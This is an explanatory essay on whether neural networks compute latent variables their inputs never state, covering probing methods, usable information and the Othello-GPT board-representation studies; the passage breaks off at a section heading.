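# Do neural networks compute variables that their inputs never state?

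## What it means for a network to compute something its input does not state

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights. It takes in a list of numbers representing, for example, pixels, words or the moves of a game, passes them through a series of layers, and outputs another list of numbers, such as a probability for each possible next word. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. Researchers inspecting trained networks have repeatedly found quantities inside them that the input does not state, such as the positions of the pieces in a network that received only a list of moves. Such a quantity is called a latent variable, meaning that it helps explain or predict the data but does not appear in them.

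Once an ordinary network has been trained, its input determines the numbers at every layer. So whatever an investigator reads from the middle of the network was, in some sense, already in the input, and it is unclear what the network could have contributed.

The puzzle bears on a long argument about sequence models, the networks that predict the next item in a text or other series. One view is that they learn only surface statistics, meaning which words tend to follow which, at enormous scale. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) cites Emily Bender and Alexander Koller for this view, who argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language has no route to its meaning. The opposing view is that predicting well is so hard that training pushes a network to build an internal model of whatever process generated the text. Beckmann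 and Queloz think that both kinds of mechanism coexist in the same network. If they are right, there is little point in asking which view is true of language models as a class, and we have to ask about particular variables in particular networks.

### Looking inside

A network's activations at a given layer are the numbers it produces there. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the input is a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, or game moves). Each token position has a vector, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares the residual stream to an addressable memory, where parts of the network write results that later parts read.

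A probe is a small classifier or regressor trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations. The researcher records the activations for many inputs, labels each input with the true value of the quantity, fits the probe, and tests it on new inputs. A linear probe can use only a weighted sum of the activations. Success shows only that the information is present in a form the probe can use. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough decoder might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would say the pond represents it. A strong probe may also compute the quantity itself. Researchers check for this with control tasks, in which the probe has to fit arbitrary labels.

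To find out whether a network uses a variable, researchers have to change the variable and observe the effect. The crudest way is ablation, which means switching units off and checking what the network can no longer do. Networks tend to spread each concept over many units and use each unit for many concepts, so the effects of ablation are hard to trace to one variable. In iterative nullspace projection, the researcher trains a linear probe to detect a property, removes the direction the probe relied on, and repeats with new probes until no linear probe can detect the property. If performance then drops, the network was probably relying on the property. Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues adapted the method in 2021 for BERT, a language model. They pushed the activation at a hidden verb towards or away from "inside a relative clause", and checked whether errors in choosing a singular or plural verb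 rose and fell as expected from the rules of grammar.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. An experimenter runs the model on "The capital of France is", stores the activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is" with one component's activation replaced by the stored one. If the answer changes to Paris, that component carried information the model uses. Millière and Buckner add a requirement from the philosophy of representation, which experimenters often skip: an internal state that represents something should also be able to misrepresent it.

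Another check, which takes little extra work, is to run the same probe on the raw input or on a network of the same design with random weights. Anything the probe recovers from either one did not come from training.

### What the data processing inequality rules out

Information theory has a theorem that looks as if it should end the discussion. Mutual information, I(X; Y), is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. The data processing inequality holds for any function t:

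I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Let X be a network's input, t(X) the activations at any layer, and Y any variable, including a latent one. Because t(X) is computed from X, it cannot contain more information about Y than X does.

If different inputs always give different activations, the activations contain as much information as the inputs. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues point out in *Conditional probing* (2021) that a function assigning each sentence its own arbitrary integer therefore keeps as much information about grammar as BERT's vectors do. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues had concluded a year earlier that, under mild conditions, a network's representation of a sentence contains exactly the information that the sentence does, which makes it hard to say what a probe is for. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the goal of probing is not to measure mutual information.

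The trouble with mutual information is that it measures what a reader could extract with unlimited computing power and, as Pimentel and Cotterell stress in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), full knowledge of the true probability distribution. For such a reader, an encrypted letter is as informative about the letter's subject as the plain text. Anyone else would have to decrypt the letter first, which would take most of the effort.

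Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make the same point with AlphaZero, the program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess and the training algorithm are both short. The trained network therefore learned next to nothing if information is measured by Shannon's method or by the length of the shortest program, which is absurd. They also trained language models on elementary cellular automata, rows of binary cells in which each cell updates according to itself and its two neighbours. They applied each of three update rules 48 times to rows of 64 cells and trained the models to predict the last row from the first. All three rules are deterministic and about equally short. The model quickly reached optimal predictions under rule 15 and made no progress under rule 30. Under rule 54 it kept improving as the computing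 budget grew, so in that case a deterministic process had produced something that a limited learner could keep learning.

The data processing inequality shows that a network cannot create information in Shannon's sense, but it does not determine whether the network has made something readable that was unreadable before.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the unlimited reader with a limited one. Choose a class 𝒱 of predictors, for example all linear ones, with the proviso that a predictor may always ignore its input. The 𝒱-entropy of Y given X is the lowest average loss that the class can approach:

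H_𝒱(Y | X) = inf over f in 𝒱 of E[ −log₂ f[x](y) ]

Here f[x](y) is the probability that the predictor f gives to the true value y after receiving x. The quantity −log₂ p is the log loss. It is 0 bits for a correct certainty and 1 bit for a fifty-fifty guess, and it grows without limit for confident errors. Usable information, which Xu and colleagues call 𝒱-information, is the improvement over predicting blind:

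I_𝒱(X → Y) = H_𝒱(Y | ∅) − H_𝒱(Y | X)

𝒱-information equals mutual information when 𝒱 contains every possible function. When 𝒱 is restricted to linear regression with Gaussian errors of fixed size, it becomes an unnormalised version of R², the share of variance explained. For restricted classes the data processing inequality can fail. For example, if X is encrypted text, t is a decryption algorithm and 𝒱 is a family of ordinary text classifiers, then I_𝒱(t(X) → Y) is well above I_𝒱(X → Y), because the classifiers cannot decrypt the text themselves.

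A much smaller example shows the mechanism. Let x₁ and x₂ be two independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The table includes a hidden unit h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

| x₁ | x₂ | y | h | x₁ + x₂ − 2h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
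| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If we don't know the input, y is as uncertain as a fair coin flip, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The two input bits together determine y, so the input carries 1 bit of information about y.

Now restrict the reader to linear predictors. Each computes a score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, and the logistic function turns the score into a probability that y = 1. Whatever the weights, the four scores obey

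s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0),

since both sides equal w₁ + w₂ + 2b. A good predictor needs low scores on the left and high scores on the right, and the equation makes every lean in the right direction cost an equal lean in the wrong one. Log loss is convex, which means that a wrong lean costs at least as much as an equal right lean saves. So the average loss can never fall below its value when all four scores are zero. That value is 1 bit, the same as predicting blind, and the usable information is 0 bits.

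A single threshold, answering 1 whenever x₁ + x₂ exceeds ½, gets three of the four answers right. The linear predictor with w₁ = w₂ = 2 and b = −1 uses this threshold, but it incurs a large loss on the fourth answer. It gives about 73% to the right answer on three inputs and 95% to the wrong answer on (1,1), so its average loss is 1.44 bits, worse than guessing. If the reader may instead apply the threshold first and then look up a probability for each side (certainly 0 below it, two chances in three of 1 above it), usable information rises to 0.31 bits. The usable information in a representation is therefore defined only relative to a class of readers.

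If the linear predictor also receives h, its loss can get arbitrarily close to 0, because y = x₁ + x₂ − 2h. Adding h raises the usable information from 0 bits to 1, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit.

The probe needs the original bits alongside h. On its own h gives only 0.31 bits about y: when h is 1, y is surely 0, and when h is 0, y is 1 two times in three. The common way to score a probe against a baseline is to subtract one performance from the other, which here gives 0.31 − 0 = 0.31 bits and undersells the hidden unit badly. Conditional probing, the method of Hewitt and colleagues, trains one probe on the baseline B and another on B together with the representation φ(X), and takes the difference:

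I_𝒱(φ(X) → Y | B) = H_𝒱(Y | B) − H_𝒱(Y | B, φ(X))

If B is the two bits and φ(X) is h, the result is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which is what h contributes. In real language models the correction is smaller, but it can change a conclusion. Hewitt and colleagues probed ELMo, an older model with two layers above its word embeddings, for coarse parts of speech. Measured by plain subtraction, the gain over the embeddings fell from 0.20 bits in the lower layer to 0.16 in the upper one. Measured by conditional probing, it fell only from 0.22 to 0.20, so about half of the apparent drop was a loss of information that the word alone already provides.

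### Why training may deserve none of the credit

The exclusive-or example does not depend on training. For instance, a hidden unit with the arbitrary weights u = ReLU(0.7x₁ − 0.4x₂ − 0.1) gives 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.2 on the four inputs, in the order of the table, and y = −2x₁ + x₂ + 5u, again exactly. Almost any unit that bends somewhere between the four points will work. A linear probe on a random network would therefore find exclusive-or because of the bend in the ReLU.

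The same thing happens in networks of practical size. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports that linear probes could read chemical properties from the activations of a graph transformer that designs candidate drug molecules. On the same 32,054 molecules, the same probes applied to an untrained copy with random weights scored within 0.036 of the trained network on every property. For drug-likeness, the scores were 0.586 with training and 0.581 without. Only the trained network produces good molecules, so training had clearly changed it, but these probes were insensitive to the change.

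Pretrained models of brain recordings do only somewhat better in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026). Three of six models classified stages of sleep no better with pretraining than with random weights, but five of the six improved with pretraining at detecting brain responses to events. Results from two sets of random weights for the same model differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115, so a small gap between a pretrained model and a single untrained one is weak evidence that pretraining made a difference.

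Sometimes comparing a trained network with a randomly weighted one suggests that the features come from training. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched three language models for meaningful features in individual dimensions and repeated the search on copies with random weights. The random copies yielded one candidate in 600 attempts, and it responded to a jumble of unrelated tokens. The outcome of this comparison is hard to predict, and a probing result is very difficult to interpret without it.

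### Three claims that run together

People who say that a network "adds structure" may mean any of three things. The first is that it adds information about the latent variable, which a deterministic network cannot do because of the data processing inequality.

People who say that a network computes something its input does not state may mean that it makes explicit a function that no simple decoder could read from the input. The exclusive-or network does this. Whether another network does it has to be tested, and the result depends on which class of decoder is allowed. Comparing the trained network with an untrained one shows how much of the effect comes from training.

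Or they may mean that the network introduces a variable that neither the data nor the task requires. The exclusive-or y is not an example, because the training labels specify it. The hidden unit h is a better candidate. It computes "both bits are 1", which the task does not require, since a network can produce identical answers without such a unit by adding ReLU(x₁ − x₂) to ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

In very small networks, researchers can count the possible explanations of how the network gets from input to output. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on exclusive-or. They found 85 sub-networks that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and each had an average of 536 consistent interpretations of its units as logic gates. They also took two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places where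 an algorithm's intermediate variables matched the activations perfectly under intervention. They found 159 such matches, including some for each algorithm.

The task does not dictate the intermediate variable, so finding out which one a network uses would be a discovery about the network. But an analyst who looks for a favourite variable may well find it, and support the finding with interventions, even when a rival explanation fits the network equally well. Méloux and colleagues found that the number of explanations grew steeply with the size of the network and shrank when they trained it on several logic gates at once, though this effect levelled off at about four gates. They concede that toy networks may be unrepresentative, but they think anyone who expects the problem to vanish at larger scale has to show why.

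A variable can be "dictated by the data" even if the process that generated the data never used it, because predicting the data may require it. Finzi and colleagues tested this with random Markov chains, in which the current symbol sets fixed probabilities for the next one. They gave a model part of the table of probabilities, hid the rest, and trained it to predict the sequence. The generator only looks up probabilities, but the model has to estimate the hidden ones from the transitions so far. Its final loss matched that of a predictor that combines lookup with estimation. They compare this informally to a murder mystery, where the author can choose the culprit first and plant the clues afterwards, but a reader who wants to predict the name has to reason backwards from the clues.

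### Learned, emergent, causal

People usually call what they hope to find in a sequence model a "world model", a term with no universally accepted definition, according to *Beyond World Models* (2025). In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) offer a definition that experimenters can test. It concerns what happens inside the network, regardless of how accurate its output is. A program could predict tic-tac-toe perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences, but they see no benefit in calling that a model of the game.

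In their notation the network is a function f from inputs X to outputs Y (so Y is now the output, and the latent variable gets a letter of its own). Cut the network at some layer with activations Z, and it factors into two parts,

f = f₂ ∘ f₁,

where f₁ takes the input to the activations and f₂ takes the activations to the output. Behind the input stands a world W, with an observation function α that turns states of the world into inputs. For a network that receives game records, W is the game in progress and α is the writing down of moves. M is a simplified description of the world, such as the board, and φ₁ is the function from the world to that description. The activations contain a world model if there is a function g, in practice a probe, such that

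φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α.

If we observe the world, run the network on that observation up to the cut, and apply the probe, we get the same result as describing the world directly.

Both g and φ₁ have to come from classes of simple functions that the researcher names in advance. Otherwise one could pick any g, define φ₁ as its output, and claim to have found a world model. The standard class for g is linear functions. The class for φ₁ is often just "descriptions that a person can understand", which Li and colleagues admit is vague. Their worked example is a neuron that Alec Radford and colleagues found in 2017 in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The world is the reviewers and their moods, the description is the mood, φ₁ is a human labeller's judgment, and g returns the neuron's value.

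So far the definition admits cases in which the network has done nothing. Hence the condition that a world model be **learned**: there is no simple function r of the raw input with

r = g ∘ f₁.

By the standard of linear probes, a network computes a variable its input does not state when a probe can read the variable from the activations but no linear function of the input gives the same result. Inputs can already contain a lot of information about such variables. For example, counts of which words occur near each other contain a rough linear representation of countries and their capitals. Physical measurements can also contain information about variables that were not measured. Takens's theorem shows that if a system with n variables evolves smoothly and someone records one number from it at each step, 2n + 1 successive readings are generally enough to reconstruct the full state, up to a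 smooth distortion. A network that predicts such readings may therefore represent the hidden dynamics faithfully, and may have done so by little more than putting successive readings side by side.

Linear functions of the input and of the activations are hard to compare when the input and the activations contain very different amounts of numbers. In that case, Li and colleagues suggest replacing f₁ with a random function and checking whether a probe still succeeds. The exclusive-or example is a reason to run this check every time. In that example, y satisfies the formula for "learned" because it is not a linear function of the two bits, even though a unit with arbitrary weights is enough to make it a linear function of the activations.

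A world model is **emergent** if there is no simple function r of the output with

r ∘ f₂ = g.

Finding sentiment inside a network trained to classify the sentiment of reviews is no surprise, since the task almost forces the network to compute it. In the exclusive-or network, y doesn't qualify for the same reason, because it is the output. The hidden unit h does qualify, because no function of y recovers it. The output y is 0 both when the two input bits are 0 and when they are 1, but h differs between those cases.

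A variable can satisfy both conditions and still be idle. Suppose the activations fall into two halves, one with a perfect picture of the world in it, and f₂ reads only the other half. So there is a third condition, that the world model be **causal**, and it comes in two strengths. A model is causally complete if some function φ₂ from the description to the output satisfies

φ₂ ∘ g = f₂,

so that the description alone settles the output. Li and colleagues think this attainable for small synthetic tasks and unlikely ever to turn up in ChatGPT. The weaker version requires only that the description settle some aspect of the output that varies. If a is the function that extracts the aspect, then

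φ₂ ∘ g = a ∘ f₂.

For the review-writing network, the aspect is the mood of the text it generates. Radford and colleagues got negative continuations when they fixed their neuron at 0 and positive ones when they fixed it at 1, although the neuron does not determine the next character. In a 2019 paper, Jonathan Donnelly and Adam Roegiest raised questions about the neuron's role in prediction, but Li and colleagues consider the paper's results unclear.

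Even the weaker formula is stricter than most experiments if its equations must hold exactly. The exclusive-or network uses h, and setting h by hand changes the output. But h alone doesn't determine any aspect of the output, because when h is 0 the output can be 0 or 1. Variables that work only in combination with others will generally fail the formula for the same reason. Experimenters usually apply a looser test, in which they change the variable inside the network and check whether the output changes as predicted. The change has to match the prediction because a large enough disturbance to any activation the network uses will change the output somehow.

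No real network satisfies any of these equations exactly. Li and colleagues treat an approximate match as evidence for a world model that explains part of the network's behaviour, and allow that rules of thumb may explain the rest. They also allow for local world models, which hold on only part of the world. For example, a language model might track the objects in one narrow kind of story but have no such model for other text. In a transformer, the layers write to the residual stream and read from it at many points, so changing the output may require editing a variable at several layers, even if a probe can read it at one.

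## The Othello board: decoding it and editing it

The best-known network that computes an unstated variable plays Othello, a two-player board game on an eight-by-eight grid. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, usually called Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves and then read the positions of the discs from its activations. Three of the six authors, Kenneth Li, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, later wrote the definition of a world model that requires it to be learned, emergent and causal. Othello-GPT suits those conditions well because anyone who knows the rules can work out the true board after every move.

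### Sixty tokens and no board

Players take turns placing a disc of their own colour, black or white, on an empty square. The new disc must trap a straight line of one or more opposing discs, in any direction, between itself and another disc of the player's colour. Every disc trapped this way changes colour. A player who cannot trap anything must pass, and the game ends when neither player can move. Whoever has more discs wins.

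Li and colleagues label the rows A to H from the top and the columns 1 to 8. Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and White with discs on D5 and E4. Black moves first and can open only at C5, D6, E3 or F4.

Suppose Black opens with C5. The new disc and the black disc on E5 trap the white disc on D5, which turns black. If White replies with C4, D4 turns white and D5 stays black. If White replies with C6, the diagonal from C6 to E4 traps D5, which turns white again. So D5 is black after "C5, C4" and white after "C5, C6", although it appears in neither record. D5 never appears in any record, because it is one of the four squares that hold a disc from the start.

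The network's vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. Each token starts with a random vector, so at first nothing in the vectors shows that C4 is next to C5. The network has eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers at each position. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), one of the recent papers on the network, reports that it has 25.3 million adjustable weights.

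Li and colleagues generated 20 million games in which both players chose legal moves at random, and trained the network to predict each move from the ones before it. The network received no board, colours or rules. Because the moves were random, knowing strategy would not help predict them, and the best possible prediction was to divide the probability among the legal moves.

The trained network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time on games it had not seen, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. A second network, trained on about 140,000 games from human championships, made an illegal top prediction 5.17% of the time.

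There are far too many possible games to memorise, but Li and colleagues still tested for memorisation. They removed every game that opens with C5, a quarter of the game tree, and trained a new network on 20 million of the remaining games. Its error rate on test games was 0.02%. They acknowledge that some boards from the missing quarter can also arise through other orders of moves. However, the network takes only moves as input, and its training data contained no sequences that open with C5.

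### Reading the board

Li and colleagues looked for a board inside the network by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations at a given layer. A probe that always outputs "empty" is right 53% of the time.

Decoding which squares are occupied is trivial. A square outside the centre holds a disc if and only if its token has occurred, because discs never leave the board. Counting the C6 tokens in the record gives 1 if C6 has a disc and 0 if it does not. Occupancy is therefore a linear function of the input, as Li and colleagues note, and finding it in the network is not evidence that the network computed anything. The case for a board inside the network has to rest on colour, because whether a move flips a disc on D5 depends on which discs lie beyond D5, and that depends on the earlier moves.

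Linear probes did badly at colour. Depending on the layer, their error rates were 20.4% to 23.1% on the trained network and 26.7% to 28.9% on an untrained one. Discs cover 47% of the squares on average, so a probe that located every disc but guessed the colours at random would be wrong on 23.5% of squares, only slightly more often than the linear probes on the trained network.

Probes with one hidden layer of ReLU units did much better. Their error fell from 11.3% after the network's first layer to 1.7% after the seventh, and rose to 4.6% after the eighth. On the untrained network, the error of the same kind of probe stayed at about 26%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but in an essentially nonlinear form.

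The untrained network is a good control. If the nonlinear probe had been working out the board from a jumbled record of moves, it should have been able to do so from the untrained network's activations as well. But the control doesn't rule out that the trained network does most of the computation needed to work out the board and the probe does the last step, which is very probably what happened.

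In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same trained network but relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy, or about one wrong square in every four boards. The table follows D5 through the example.

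| Moves so far | Player to move | Colour of D5 | New label of D5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | Black | white | yours |
| C5 | White | black | yours |
| C5, C4 | Black | black | mine |
| C5, C6 | Black | white | yours |

The two sets of labels carry the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is, but they are not equally easy for a linear probe. For a square with a disc on it, let m be +1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours". Let t be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. Then the colour is

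c = m × t,

with +1 for black and −1 for white. A product of two signs is the exclusive-or of the previous section in another notation, so even if a network's activations contain both m and t in perfectly linear form, a linear probe for black and white can find the discs and then has to guess their colours, apart from whatever regularities the games happen to have. A hidden layer of ReLU units is enough to compute the product.

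This explanation also requires t, whose turn it is, to be available in the network. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin (2024) trained a similar network on 5 million games and found that a linear probe could read whose turn it was with more than 99% accuracy. Working out the turn is slightly harder than it looks because a pass breaks the alternation between players.

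In hindsight, "mine" and "yours" are the obvious labels, because the network predicts moves for Black and White alternately and the rules are the same for both. Nanda and colleagues describe the episode as a warning about projecting human preconceptions onto a network. I think the warning applies to positive results as much as negative ones. The nonlinear probe found the colours that people see on the board because it could convert "mine" and "yours" into those colours.

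The mine/yours probes almost certainly peak after the seventh layer, at 99.6%, although Nanda and colleagues list that figure under x⁶. The columns of their results are labelled x⁰ to x⁷, but the two rows seem to start at different points in the network. In the row for linear black/white probes, x⁰ appears to be the vector before any layer has run. Accuracy there is 62.2%, about the same as the 61.8% from always naming the most common state of each square at each move number, and it rises to 74.8% at x¹. The mine/yours row begins at 90.9%, almost certainly after the first layer. For *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own eight-layer network and numbered its layers 1 to 8. Their mine/yours accuracies for the first three layers were 90.8%, 94.8% and 97.1%, almost exactly those that Nanda and colleagues list under x⁰, x¹ and x².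 The fair comparison after one layer is therefore 90.9% for mine/yours against 74.8% for black/white.

Nanda and colleagues' baseline for an untrained network is hard to interpret. Their table of accuracies lists values of 34 to 37%, well below the 53% from always answering "empty", and they don't explain why. Li and colleagues' linear probes were right about 71 to 73% of the time on random weights. If Nanda and colleagues' values are really error rates, the accuracy would be 63 to 66%, which is closer to the earlier result but still lower. The mine/yours probes beat the untrained network by a wide margin on either reading, but the unclear baseline makes it hard to say how much training added.

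*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) provides a better baseline, a version of the input that records the discs as players placed them, without later colour changes. In conditional probing against this record, the network's activations add nothing for black/white labels (accuracy changes by −0.001), so where players had placed their discs explained everything that linear probes had read about absolute colour. For mine/yours labels, the activations add 0.180 to accuracy. That gain requires working out which discs have changed colour, which a linear probe cannot do from the record of placements. The mine/yours board therefore meets the condition of being learned, but occupancy does not.

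The board is also emergent, because the list of legal moves does not determine it. White can reply with C4, C6 or E6 whether Black opens with C5 or D6. A perfect predictor of random play would give each reply a probability of one third in both cases, so nobody could tell from its output whether the black disc was on C5 or D6. In a crowded position, the output would also leave the colours of many discs undetermined, because they don't affect which moves are legal.

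### Changing the board

To find out whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues changed it and watched the predictions. They ran the network on a partial game and stopped after the fourth layer, at the position of the latest move. They chose a target board B′ that differed from the true one in a single disc, and computed the loss L of the nonlinear probe p against that target. Training a probe normally adjusts its weights to fit the activations. Here they kept the weights fixed and adjusted the activation x by gradient descent, in steps of size α:

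x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

The next layer partly undoes the edit because it takes in information from earlier positions, which still encode the old board. The researchers therefore repeated the edit after every layer up to the last.

The game C5, C4 shows what a successful edit should do. After these two moves, White holds C4, D4 and E4, Black holds C5, D5 and E5, and Black can legally play B3, C3, D3, E3 or F3. If D5 turns white, only C3 and E3 stay legal, because the other three moves each require a black disc on D5 at the far end of a line.

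To score an edit, Li and colleagues counted the legal moves on the target board and took the same number of top predictions from the network. They then counted each illegal move among those predictions and each legal move missing from them as an error. In the example, the target board has two legal moves, C3 and E3. If the edit had no effect and the network's top two predictions were B3 and C3, the score would be two errors, one for including B3 and one for leaving out E3.

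Across 1,000 boards that can arise in legal play, the average number of errors was 2.68 without an edit and 0.12 with one. Each wrong move counts as two errors, so an average of 0.12 means about six wrong moves per hundred cases.

They then repeated the test with 1,000 boards that cannot arise in legal play. The edited board in the example is one of these, because the only two-move game that puts discs on C4 and C5 is C5, C4, and it leaves D5 black. The network could not have learned from any training game which moves are legal on such a board, so a stored table of which moves tend to follow which others would be useless. The errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The later layers were evidently deriving the legal moves from the edited board, using the rules or something that gives nearly the same answers.

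Li and colleagues also used the edits to explain single predictions. They changed each disc in turn in the network's internal representation of the board and recorded how much the probability of its top-ranked move fell. In the network trained on random games, the discs that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. Many other discs also mattered in the network trained on championship games, which makes sense because the players in those games were trying to win.

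Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient descent with addition. A linear probe assigns each square one direction in the residual stream for "mine", one for "yours" and one for "empty". To turn an opponent's disc on D5 into one's own, they added the "mine" direction for D5, multiplied by a constant, at each layer:

x′ = x + α p_d

where p_d is the chosen direction. On 1,000 test cases the average was 2.72 errors without an edit, 0.12 with the gradient method and 0.10 with addition. The simpler method is also the more convincing one. Gradient descent searches for whatever activation satisfies the probe, and might find a strange one, but a fixed direction leaves much less room for that. They also erased discs, making the network treat a square as empty although its token was in the record. The gradient method cut the errors in this test from 2.73 to 0.11, and they judged their additions equally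 effective.

Baldwin found that an addition at a single layer could be enough. He could even put a disc on a square that no player had used. But the edits sometimes affected other squares. He changed A1 from white to black, which should not have affected the legal moves. The probe showed that B2 had turned black too, and the network gave a low probability to the legal move B4. The directions for A1 and B2 were not fully independent. That could be a feature of the network, or the probe could have picked up a correlation between the two squares in the training games.

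In his most drastic edit, he inverted the probe's matrix to construct a full 512-number vector from the board of a different game, and overwrote the residual stream with it. This also erased anything the network had computed at that position that was not part of the probe's board. In roughly 28,000 trials, the edit worked best after layers 4 and 5. The probabilities were imperfect, but in his examples the network clearly separated legal from illegal moves on the substituted board. When he overwrote an earlier layer, the network mostly restored the true board. Overwriting a later one erased what it had already computed about the legal moves.

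This comes close to causal completeness. The choice of labels matters again, because a board marked "mine", "yours" and "empty" determines the legal moves, while one marked "black", "white" and "empty" determines them only if one also knows whose turn it is. Baldwin's test does not prove causal completeness, since the later layers could use earlier positions that his edit did not change. The weaker form of the causal condition has very good support.

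### Readable boards that do nothing

The evidence that the network uses the board holds for some layers but not others. Hazineh and colleagues took a position with two possible next moves, each leading to a different board. They ran the network on the game with one move and, at a single layer, replaced the activation so that the probe would decode the board from the other move. If the network uses the board at that layer, its scores for the following move should become more like those it gives after the other move. Averaged over 50 games, the replacement had this effect mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. It had no effect in the last two layers, although the probes there were 99.5% accurate.

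This is probably because the network has already used the board by then. Li and colleagues had also noticed that when their own edits started too late, too few layers remained to turn the new board into new moves. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to where the network uses a variable.

Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller networks. One with a single layer and a single attention head (the component that copies information between positions) made legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes could read the board from one-layer networks about as well as from the first layer of the large one, but editing the board there had no effect. The only step after that layer is a linear one that turns the activation into scores, and the legality of a move is not a linear function of the board, so the network doesn't use the board at the point where the probe reads it. A network with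 four layers and one head responded to edits much as the large one did.

Even in the large network, the board does not fully explain how legal moves are predicted. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the usual account, in which the network first updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues checked this order by finding the earliest layer at which all 64 squares were correct and the earliest at which the top predictions were all legal. From about move 30 onwards, the predictions sometimes became legal at an earlier layer than the board became correct, and this was more common towards the end of the game. The effect remained when the test required only 90% of the squares to be correct, or only the squares that make the moves legal. Edits to the board still worked after move 30, so the network probably uses its board alongside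 another method that takes less computation and finds legal moves when the game board is crowded.

Baldwin studied a variable that was easy to read but, unlike the disc colours in Othello-GPT, hard to edit. He generated games in which each player preferred moves near one corner of the board, and trained a new network on them. A probe could identify the preferred corner with up to 99% accuracy. But a probe on the original network, which had not been trained on such games, reached 93%, because a cluster of discs in one corner reveals the preference. When he tried to edit the preference inside the new network, he could sometimes change its top predicted move, but he could not switch the preference to the opposite corner, and stronger edits made the predictions incoherent.

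### Seven other language models

The evidence above comes from small transformers that researchers trained for the purpose. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the question to seven language models: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They trained each one on Othello moves, both from scratch and after training on text. With the full set of random games, every version made illegal predictions less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, error rates were 2.8% to 6.2%. Training on text first often made the models less accurate. With the full set of championship games, GPT-2 made illegal predictions 5.6% of the time when trained from scratch and 13.6% when trained on text first.

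Yuan and Søgaard compared the models with each other instead of training probes. They used a technique from machine translation that matches the words of two languages without a dictionary. For each pair of models, they looked for a linear map that would align one model's final-layer vectors on Othello games with the other's. The unsupervised version does not use information about which vectors belong to the same position. A separate network learns to distinguish the mapped vectors from the other model's actual vectors, training adjusts the map until the two are hard to tell apart, and further steps refine the match. The score is the average cosine similarity of the matched vectors, which measures how closely they point in the same direction.

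The unsupervised scores ranged from 72.6% to 97.2%, although the paper's summary gives a figure of up to 99%. Yuan and Søgaard consider these scores much stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes, and say the models can identify the right positions on a board without supervision.

That conclusion goes too far, because the procedure never uses a board. It maps one model's vectors to another's. Two models that predict the same moves have many things in common besides disc colours, such as the number of moves played, the squares already taken and the moves they will predict. Occupancy alone, which is linear in the input, could produce some of the similarity. Running the same alignment on untrained models would indicate roughly how much.

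The models in the comparison were also inaccurate. Yuan and Søgaard used versions trained from scratch on only 20,000 games, and on random games these predicted illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time. The highest score, 97.2%, was for BART and Mistral, which both predicted illegal moves about a third of the time. The same two models scored only 79.1% when the method had matched pairs to learn from, which is odd because it had more information. Two networks can evidently agree very closely without either having an accurate board.

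Yuan and Søgaard also looked at which tokens had similar vectors. In examples from their two best models, the square most similar to the predicted move was adjacent to it, which suggests that the models had learned something about the layout of the grid. But the layout is the same in every game, whereas a model has to work out the colour of D5 from each new list of moves. The fully trained versions probably do track colours, since they make so few illegal predictions, but confirming this would require running mine/yours probes and edits on each of them.

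## The Othello board: how it is computed and what happens when the rules change

Probes can read a board from Othello-GPT, and editing that board changes the moves the network predicts. Neither result explains how the network gets from a list of moves to the board. It could apply one general procedure for updating positions, or it could add up hundreds of rules that each cover a few squares. If it adds up rules, it is less clear that the network has a board rather than a collection of rules that happen to agree with one.

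### Eight layers for sixty moves

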